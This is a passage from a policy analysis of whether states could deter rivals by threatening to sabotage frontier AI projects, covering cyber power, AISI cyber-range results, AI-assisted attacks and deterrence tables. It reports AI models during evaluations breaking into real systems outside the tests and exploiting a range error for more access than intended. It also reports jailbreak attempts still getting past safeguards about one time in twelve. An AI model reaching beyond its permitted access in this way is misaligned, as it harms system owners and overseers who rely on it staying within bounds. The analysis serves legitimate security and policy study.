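| North Korea | Tier Three | Outside top ten | WannaCry, 2017 | OC4 |
| Most smaller states | Not ranked | Not ranked | None known | OC3 or below |

The Belfer index is a poor guide to which states could sabotage a rival's AI project. It combines capability with intent across eight objectives, including control of information. MeriTalk's *US Ranks Number 1 in New Cyber Power Report* lists Vietnam eighth, with Israel outside the top ten. SecureWorld's *Top 30 National Cyber Power Index* (2022) attributes Russia's rise above the United Kingdom partly to its domestic surveillance. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The World's 30 Cyber Superpowers* (2023) reports that the index's compilers suspected China,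 Israel, Iran and North Korea of hiding some of their capabilities.

IISS thought that American offensive cyber capability was probably the most developed in the world, but Breaking Defense quoted it as saying that the full potential "remains largely undemonstrated". Newspapers took IISS's ranking to mean that China was a decade behind. Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, warned Western governments not to be reassured by this, because China's leaders were following a long-term strategy.

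Budgets and headcounts are also not enough to establish which states could disrupt a rival's AI project. RAND cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, a hint from the FBI director in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an alleged North Korean cyber budget of $400 million to $800 million a year. A single operation at the top of RAND's scale could cost one to two and a half years of that North Korean budget. But Smeets considers such counts almost meaningless, since 50 hackers with the right skills may be more useful than 500. He would rather judge states by detailed reports on their operations. Western security companies seldom publish such reports about Western governments, so the public record probably understates what the United States and its allies can do.

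Russia has the most experience of attacking infrastructure in wartime, though its cyberattacks did little to help its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. North Korea's WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals, and in February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. These operations show that Iran and North Korea can seriously harm companies abroad, but not that either could disable a well-guarded AI developer for months.

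### Why smaller states struggle

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022). But only a few states actively conduct cyber operations, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of Smeets's book on the subject.

Smeets lists five things a cyber force needs: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and a suitable organisation. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, the force needs analysts who know the target country, engineers who understand the machinery, and lawyers. It also needs a range to practise on. Many European states have ranges that cost a few million, while the US Army is investing about a billion dollars in one.

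Legal limits can constrain a state's cyber force as much as money. Smeets notes that the German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, even to spy. At the time of his interview, the Dutch command had never carried out an operation independently. A force under these rules cannot prepare access to a foreign AI project before a crisis, and once the crisis begins it is probably too late to start. Britain has reduced the problem by combining military and intelligence staff in its National Cyber Force.

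States can't rely much on borrowing access from an ally. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets advises them to expect little such help. An ally that shared its access to a rival's systems would risk losing it through the borrower's mistake.

Small states and even individuals can still cause damage if they do not mind whom they hit or when. Smeets compares this to smashing the window of any parked car to steal a handbag. Stealing a particular handbag from a particular moving car at two o'clock takes far more preparation, and so does sabotaging a chosen AI project at the critical moment.

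### Volt Typhoon and the problem of revealing a threat

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies any involvement.

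Volt Typhoon has not caused any publicly known outage, and its known targets were not AI projects. It is therefore better evidence that China could punish the United States than that it could stop an American training run. Large data centres depend on the grid, but they have some backup power, and an attack on the electricity supply would also affect hospitals and homes. The group's intrusions do show that Chinese hackers can stay inside American networks for years, which is the hardest part of sabotaging them.

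Secret access to a network, like hidden drones, is hard to use as a deterrent because a rival that learns of the access will try to close it. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox. They quote the 2023 cyber strategy in which the Pentagon admitted that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used alone have little deterrent effect.

A state with many separate ways into a target can risk revealing more when it threatens sabotage. Suppose that any one of them is enough for an attack, and that a search prompted by the threat has a 70% chance of finding each. A state with one way in has a 30% chance of keeping it, while a state with five has an 83% chance of keeping at least one, if the discoveries are independent. In practice, finding one intrusion often helps investigators find the next, so the advantage is smaller. But it still favours the United States and China, which can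 maintain many ways in at once, over a middle power that has spent years gaining one.

Volt Typhoon could still serve as a threat after it was exposed. The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of American routers, but Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told Congress that what her agency had found was probably "the tip of the iceberg". *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans took this as a warning. If that reading is right, China got some deterrent value from access that the United States already knew about. But the message concerned a war over Taiwan, and the Americans did not learn from it which systems China could still disable.

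Russia can also point to its past attacks on Ukraine, and Ukraine can point to its drone raid, without revealing any access they have to a rival's project. But those attacks were on other states, and the rival may believe its own defences are better.

### The defences of American and Chinese developers

RAND matches each level of attacker with a security level (SL) that should stop it. In 2024 it judged that SL5, meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. They expect SL4 and SL5 to require significant changes that make researchers' work harder, and possibly government help. On this evidence, a determined American or Chinese intelligence agency could probably hack most AI companies.

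The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about how much protection is possible. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND designed these levels to prevent theft, so they are only a rough guide to defending against sabotage. Slowing the flow of data out of a building makes theft harder but does not stop an intruder from damaging what is inside. RAND also recommends keeping model weights in as few places as possible, whereas a developer worried about sabotage would want copies at several sites.

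American companies have disclosed more about their security than Chinese ones. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

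Evidence from China consists mostly of isolated incidents. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had left a database with chat records and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek was then a small company that had suddenly become famous, so the lapse may not be typical. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have less to lose from theft, but sabotage would hurt them as much as it would hurt other developers.

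Chinese developers have depended heavily on American chips and software, which may give American agencies opportunities for hacking that China lacks. Moving to Huawei's chips would reduce this dependence but might not keep the Americans out. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 show that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters.

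## Does AI that can hack narrow the gap between strong and weak states?

AI that can hack probably widens the gap between strong and weak states when the target is a frontier project, because its defenders can get the best models first. It helps almost any attacker against poorly defended targets. Few states have had enough skilled hackers to sabotage anything important abroad, but in 2026 AI models began doing much of that work. A government that could download such a model might need far fewer hackers. However, the strongest models belong to a few American companies, which decide who may use them. The United States could therefore have both the best attackers and the first chance to fix the weaknesses in its own systems.

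### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published its latest evidence on the strongest models on 1 December 2026. It had tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weaknesses planted by the designers for the models to find.

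Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%. Its median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*), compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

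The best result in April was much weaker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of AISI's 10 attempts, against a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since then as a rapid advance. The two results come from different cyber ranges and different companies' models, so they show the direction of progress better than its exact speed.

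### What the result means for a defended AI laboratory

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but, unlike a well-run AI laboratory, had nobody to investigate an alarm or throw the intruder out. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of doing so, a figure invented for illustration. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then have about a 20% chance of finishing before the team stopped it, and one lasting 42.6 hours only a 1% chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 57% chance. Faster models are therefore more dangerous even if they are no more skilful. An attacker could also pay another $168 and try again, although a laboratory that had just caught one intruder would be looking for the next.

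Human defenders also miss intrusions. Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gained control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

The models in AISI's test also had more access than AISI intended. An error in the range's router let them pose as computers inside the network and reach its protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model could enter a laboratory from the internet, but better evidence of what it could do once it had access through a spy, a stolen password or a careless supplier. States with capable intelligence services are the most likely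 to get such access.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and disabled a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. It was harder in other ways, because real networks are larger and usually contain old equipment and forgotten accounts. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

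OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support that rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. AISI's observations are closer to the second criterion. Tests on real software and devices suggested more limited ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

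Taking over Windows computers is also not enough to delay a frontier project by months, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models could do lasting damage.

### Cheap tools in many hands

Attackers far less capable than a major intelligence agency are already using AI. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine free hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The software lets a model search a target's systems exhaustively, learn from each failure and keep going at little cost.

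The FBI's broader warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes automated campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The AI tools help with every stage from scouting a network to stealing its data, and gain control by quickly combining several minor configuration errors. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on American public bodies and infrastructure.

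Withdrawing a tool does little to stop its spread. ARTEX, the best-known tool, appeared in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

None of this shows that a small state could disable a frontier project. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it. A developer that neglects basic security could still be vulnerable. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests,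 mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Some of the attacks in Britain caused downtime (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), but a short interruption would barely delay a frontier project.

Money would hardly limit an attacker that had a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. One million dollars, the most that RAND's scale assigns to a crime syndicate's operation, would pay for nearly 6,000 runs of the Zero Energy attack at the median cost. But AI replaces only part of a cyber force. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

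Hospitals, ministries and small utilities are much easier targets than AI projects, so the spread of AI hacking tools helps weaker states punish a rival more than it helps them stop its AI project. It also exposes them to punishment, because a poor country's own hospitals would probably be at least as easy to disrupt as its rival's.

### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that American agencies and AISI also received access, and that Anthropic offered it to the European Union. It also reports that OpenAI gave its own cyber model to the European Commission and to vetted defenders. Most other governments had access to neither model.

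Chatham House, a British think tank, says middle powers can either align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to their models, or coordinate with one another by sharing information, setting up cross-border response teams and bargaining as a bloc. It prefers coordination, partly because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Either option could improve a country's defences but would do little for its ability to attack AI projects abroad, since an American company is unlikely to let a foreign government use its model against an American AI project.

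Britain is in an unusual position because AISI ran the Astra models with their safeguards off. This gives British defenders early warning, but permission to test the models does not extend to using them in attacks. Ordinary customers face tighter limits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though about one in twelve still got through Astra's safeguards.

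China has strong models of its own, but in mid-2026 they were well behind American models at hacking. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a joint British and American assessment in July gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Experienced hackers can partly make up for a weaker model. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August.

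### The lag of open models against the speed of patching

A state that cannot get the strongest closed models has to wait for open ones to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate. Users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, and running it can cost very little. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but the DeepSeek model got less far.

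AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April, but they have since come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model released in November is roughly level with a closed one from June. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if open models continue to lag by four to seven months, they will match it between about March and June 2027.

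All of these open models come from Chinese companies, so small states' access to AI that can hack depends partly on China. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the lag would grow for everyone else.

A constant lag still leaves open models far behind the best closed ones. AISI measures progress by how long a task a model can complete reliably, based on the time the task would take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only 36 to 55% as long as the best closed models can. A laboratory could stay ahead of open models indefinitely if it improved its defences as fast as the frontier moves, but if it stopped improving them, open models would catch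 up within a few months.

The lag gives defenders time to patch their systems. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw today, and defenders with access to it start patching at once. If they patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months, and an open model catches up after *L* months, the share of the originally vulnerable systems still unpatched at that point is 2^(−*L*/*h*).

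| Time to repair half of the vulnerable systems | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 1 year | 79% | 67% |

If defenders patch quickly, users of the best models have a few weeks to exploit a new flaw, which is mostly closed by the time users of open models can exploit it. Both groups find plenty of open targets when patching is slow, so the lag between open models and the best ones hardly matters. Partial patching helps more when an attack needs several flaws at once. If each of three flaws has an independent 40% chance of still being open, the chance that all three are open is about 6%.

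The table is too optimistic for flaws that a published repair reveals. Developers of shared software often publish a repair before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw, so the months of lag give no protection. The risk depends instead on the time between the repair's publication and its installation.

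Software developers are finding flaws faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in October 2026. In early November officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. Few hospitals or small governments could do that, but a frontier AI developer has the engineers and models to come much closer, at least for its own software. The control systems for power and cooling are harder to patch because operators are reluctant to interrupt them and often depend on outside suppliers for updates.

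The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet rely on autonomous systems to act for them. A mistake by an automated defender could shut down the network it protects, while an attacker whose agent breaks something loses little. The FBI still recommends automating urgent steps such as isolating an affected computer, because waiting for human approval gives a fast attacker too much time.

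Patching also makes it harder for the strongest states to hack others. Chinese developers use Linux too, so when an American company finds and fixes a flaw in it, the fix closes a possible way into Chinese data centres once those developers install it. An American agency that keeps a flaw secret for future sabotage now has to expect that someone else's model will find it within months.

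## Which pairs of states could deter each other?

Only the United States and China could plausibly deter each other by threatening sabotage, and the American threat is much stronger than the Chinese one. Russia could threaten both countries' projects, but neither could make the same threat in return because Russia has no frontier project. No middle power acting alone could stop an American or Chinese project.

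### The directed pairs

Any verdict depends on how much delay counts as success. The table below follows Delaney in requiring at least six months. It assumes peacetime, today's data centres and a threat of denial alone. Each pair has two rows, one for each direction, with the same verdict in both. The confidence levels are judgements, and the cyber entries are rough because governments hide most of their cyber capabilities.

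| Threatener → target | Kinetic reach | Cyber reach | Does the target have a frontier project? | Likely retaliation | Verdict for the pair (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States → China | Strong near the coast, costly inland | Strong | Yes, some months behind | Missiles at American bases; hacking; possibly nuclear | Mutual but unequal (low) |
| China → United States | Weak against American sites, strong against Taiwanese factories | Strong | Yes | Strikes on Chinese AI sites; chip embargo; possibly nuclear | Mutual but unequal (low) |
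| Russia → United States | Moderate | Strong | Yes | Strikes on Russian forces; possibly nuclear | One-way, from Russia (low) |
| United States → Russia | Strong | Strong | No | Missiles; hacking; possibly nuclear | One-way, from Russia (low) |
| Russia → China | Moderate | Strong | Yes | Loss of trade; missiles; possibly nuclear | One-way, from Russia (low) |
| China → Russia | Moderate | Strong | No | Missiles; possibly nuclear | One-way, from Russia (low) |
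| Japan or South Korea → China | Coastal factories and a few northern sites | Limited | Yes | Missiles; loss of trade | None (medium) |
| China → Japan or South Korea | Strong | Strong | No | American intervention | None (medium) |
| India → China | Weak | Limited | Yes | Missiles; border war | None (high) |
| China → India | Strong | Strong | No | Missiles; possibly nuclear | None (high) |
| Taiwan → China | Coastal factories | Limited | Yes | Blockade or invasion | None (high) |
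| China → Taiwan | Strong | Strong | No, but it makes the chips | Possible American intervention | None (high) |
| Britain or France → United States | A few submarines | Moderate | Yes | Loss of American military support | None (high) |
| United States → Britain or France | Strong | Strong | No | Loss of bases and cooperation | None (high) |
| Israel → Iran | Strong | Strong | No | Missiles and drones | None (high) |
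| Iran → Israel | Moderate | Moderate | No | Air strikes | None (high) |
| Iran → United States | Gulf sites only | Moderate | Yes | Air strikes | None (high) |
| United States → Iran | Strong | Strong | No | Attacks on Gulf data centres | None (high) |

### The United States and China

To delay the other's AI project, the United States would have to destroy much less compute than China would. If US compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the US project needs only as much compute as the country has today, China must destroy about 61% of today's amount to cause a six-month delay, because 2.6^0.5 is 1.61. If China's compute grows by only 50% a year, the United States must destroy about 22% of China's current compute to cause the same delay. With 75% of the world's compute in the United States and 15% in China, as in the 2025 dataset, China would have to destroy about fourteen times as much as the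 United States would.

The gap widens if the project needs twice as much compute as the country has now. To cause a six-month delay, the United States would then have to destroy about 45% of Chinese compute. China could not cause the same delay even by destroying every American data centre, since replacements would make up the loss in about five months. American technology companies have plenty of money for replacements, at least before an attack. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP.

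China can do more damage by attacking the chip factories in Taiwan, but only if it attacks well before American companies have installed the chips their project needs. American bombers could still attack Chinese data centres in the final months.

The strike-model paper goes further and calls a pre-emptive Chinese strike "almost infeasible". China would have to destroy more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to fight far from home, and it would damage its own supply of chips. A proportionate American reply would then leave China further behind than before. Delaney, however, expects that a determined China could sabotage American AI "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons.

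These judgements concern different kinds of attack. The strike model covers physical attacks on dozens of sites. Delaney's ladder starts with hacking, moves on to covert sabotage by hired criminals and the assassination of leading researchers, and then reaches missiles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components could carry hidden access into American data centres, and that Beijing uses people with family or financial ties to China as intelligence sources.

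Delaney points out that even without access to American models, China could claim to have planted malicious code in them, which might stop the US government from trusting them with military tasks. The bluff would work only because Chinese hackers have got into so many American networks before.

Even if China cannot cripple American AI with missiles, it may be able to slow it down through hacking and covert sabotage. It is much less certain that these could delay it by a total of six months. Stuxnet, the best-documented case, did damage that would delay an AI project by about six weeks.

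### Delaney's estimate

Delaney multiplies the probabilities of three premises, each conditional on the ones before it, to estimate a roughly 25% chance of China restraining the United States.

| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI systems automate AI research | Even superintelligence might not neutralise China's nuclear weapons |
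| China then delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear retaliation and a wider war |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders might think China was bluffing |

Near-total disempowerment means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power.

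The second premise combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do enough damage. Suppose Delaney's 60% comes from an 80% chance that China tries and a 75% chance that it succeeds if it does. If the chance of success were 40%, the second premise would fall to 32% and the product of the premises to about 13%. The actual drop would be larger, because a US government that expected little damage would also be less likely to back down.

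China can deter an American project only if it also recognizes the danger in time. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China would be unlikely to miss a project close to superintelligence, since it could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Delaney is less sure that China would recognize the danger, because many influential people there doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence and might dismiss accurate intelligence about American progress.

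The threat is meant to influence the US government, but private companies run the American projects. Delaney expects the government to become more involved if China attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the government might buy powerful AI from the companies or become more closely intertwined with them. The government has already awarded defence contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

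Delaney gives no estimate for the opposite case, in which the United States tries to stop China. The United States could do the damage more easily, but it has a weaker motive. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which favors restraint, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. If American leaders agreed, they would have little reason to risk a war, so their threats would have little credibility with China.

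*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, nevertheless recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, included strikes on Chinese data centres among the options, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The same article quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might one day use them.

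Chinese readers may mistake an exercise for a threat, although the two are very different. American coverage could reinforce that impression. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported the proposal as a call to begin preparing drills.

Stokes also admitted that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to obtain technical secrets by spying. The United States might therefore be able to bomb a Chinese project but not know when the project had become dangerous. It might also have little to deter, since AGI, according to CNAS, is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

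Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Each side could use the channel to explain what it would regard as a dangerous project. The channel would do less to persuade the United States that China could carry out a threat against sites in Texas or Tennessee.

### Russia can threaten projects but has none to lose

Russia has more missiles that can reach the American interior than China does, and a long record of destructive hacking. It could also reach TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, Taiwan, which is about 2,260 km from Vladivostok and within range of a cruise missile fired from Russian airspace. But an attack there would hurt China, Russia's most important partner, as well as the United States.

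Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, as Delaney suggests, but it has less use for the resulting delay, because China might catch up in a year while Russia is perhaps three to five years behind. Russia could use the time to bargain. In one scenario presented with the strike model, the leader of a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own threatens both American and Chinese projects to prolong the period in which it can negotiate from strength.

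If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that Russia might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotage or theft, making American data centres harder to sabotage could push it towards a wider war instead of making it give up. Russia's choice depends largely on whether its leaders think their nuclear arsenal would survive. Delaney expects even superintelligence to struggle to disable every warhead, and if Russian leaders agreed, they could tolerate an American lead. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could make it much easier to find submarines and missiles, which would give Russia more reason to act early.

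The United States cannot restrain Russia by threatening Russian AI. Ukraine knocked out roughly a ninth of Russia's data centre capacity in October 2026, but Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centres. The United States would have to threaten something Russia values more, such as its armed forces or oil exports. But Western governments have already imposed many of the sanctions they could threaten, and heavy strikes on Russian forces would risk nuclear war.

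The table therefore gives Russia one-way deterrence against the United States, but with low confidence. Russia could probably delay an American project by some months if it used most of its long-range missiles. It seems very unlikely to do so in peacetime, and the United States might not believe such a threat.

Russia's threat against China is easier to carry out, since Russian bombers could hit Horinger without leaving Russian airspace. But it is even less credible, because China buys much of Russia's oil and supplies many of the electronics that its weapons industry needs. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state deploying transformative AI would seem most threatening to countries not allied with it. By that reasoning, Russia should fear an American project more than a Chinese one. If the danger is that the developers lose control, though, friendly states are also at risk, and Hendrycks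 and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned.

Sabotaging only the American project would also give China the lead. If Russia wanted to avoid domination by anyone, it would have to hold back both countries' projects.

### China and its neighbours

Japan and South Korea could damage Chinese chip factories, and South Korea could reach two large data centres. Neither is likely to threaten this alone, because China could answer with far more missiles. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for nuclear protection, so they would want American approval before starting a war that American forces would have to join. In practice, their missiles add to the American threat against China.

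They also give China a way to punish the United States indirectly. American bases in Japan and South Korean factories that make memory for American AI chips are much closer to China than any site in the United States. China could also threaten Japan and South Korea to keep them from helping an American attack, though neither has a frontier project for China to deter.

India has nuclear weapons and a long border with China, but few of its conventional missiles could reach important Chinese AI sites. Even its newer cruise missiles would mainly threaten the area around Chengdu. India would have to destroy 22% of Chinese compute to cause a six-month delay, and there is no evidence that Chengdu holds anything close to that share.

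Taiwan's position is the most lopsided. By common estimates, its longest-range cruise missiles can reach Shanghai, about 690 km from Taipei, so Taiwan could hit some Chinese chip factories. But China could respond with a blockade or invasion. Taiwan would need those missiles to defend itself, and it would gain little by using them against a Chinese AI project that threatened it no more than the Chinese army already does.

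### American allies and the United States

Some American allies may want to slow American AI down, especially if they fear its developers will lose control of it. Britain and France have submarines they could threaten to use against the United States, but the threat would not be believable because both countries depend on American help for their security. Britain even carries its nuclear warheads on missiles leased from the United States.

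The United States would have little need for sabotage to stop an allied project. It controls much of the chip supply, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that the country could cut off chips to foreign projects it regarded as a threat. This leverage is one-way, but it differs from sabotage deterrence and depends on allies having no good alternative supplier.

### Israel, Iran and the Gulf

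Israel and Iran have each attacked the other's territory and can deter each other from many things, but neither has a frontier AI project to give up. If Iran began one, Israel and the United States would probably treat it much as they treated Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran's best AI targets are American data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that sites abroad may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The damage to a frontier project would be modest. Stargate UAE could hold 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. If the capacity on Epoch AI's American list grew 2.6-fold a year from July 2026, the UAE site would make up about 5% of the two combined in 2028. Losing the whole site would delay an American project by about three weeks.

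### When retaliation stops a state from using its reach

Sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while also hardening them. An attacker would then have to weigh the benefit of stopping a project against the retaliation it expected.

Suppose that defeating a rival's project is worth 100 units to the attacker, that an attack succeeds with probability *s*, and that it provokes retaliation with probability 0.8. If retaliation would do the attacker *R* units of harm, attacking is worthwhile when 100·*s* is greater than 0.8·*R*. An attacker with an *s* of 0.5 would risk retaliation of up to about 62 units, while one with an *s* of 0.1 would risk only about 12. States with weaker cyber and strike capabilities are easier to deter because their attacks are less likely to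 succeed.

The target can work this out too. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 90% chance of attacking and a 50% chance of succeeding if it did, and it needed to add punishment worth 39 to deter a project worth 100. If fear of retaliation cuts the chance of attack to 50%, the punishment needed rises to 110, which is more than the project is worth.

The threat of retaliation in kind restrains China more than Russia, which has little AI to lose. A Chinese attack would invite strikes on China's own data centres and factories, and China would lose any chance of overtaking the United States.

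Nuclear weapons limit both the attacker and the victim. A state that might bomb an American or Chinese data centre has to consider a nuclear reply, however unlikely. But if the attacker also has nuclear weapons, the victim has to limit its response. Russia could therefore take risks against the United States that Iran could not, even if both had the same conventional missiles. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, so against China they would depend on American willingness to risk nuclear retaliation on their behalf.

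Secret sabotage may avoid retaliation because the victim cannot be sure whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require the victim to know who is responsible, since the risk of losing the project is enough to discourage the victim. But a state that wants concessions has to reveal that it is behind the threat. Uncertainty is also dangerous because if Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, the United States might blame China, which has a stronger public record of hiding in American networks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists how to stay credible when responsibility is disputed as one of the problems that an American policy for deterring attacks on AI would have to solve.

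### If states disperse or bury their compute, or threaten punishment

The verdicts would change if governments moved their compute or if the threatener aimed at something else.

| Pair | Dispersed compute | Buried compute | Threat of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Closer to one-way, from the United States | One-way by bombing, from the United States; possibly mutual by hacking | Mutual |
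| Russia and the United States | Weaker Russian threat | Russia left mainly with hacking | Mutual |
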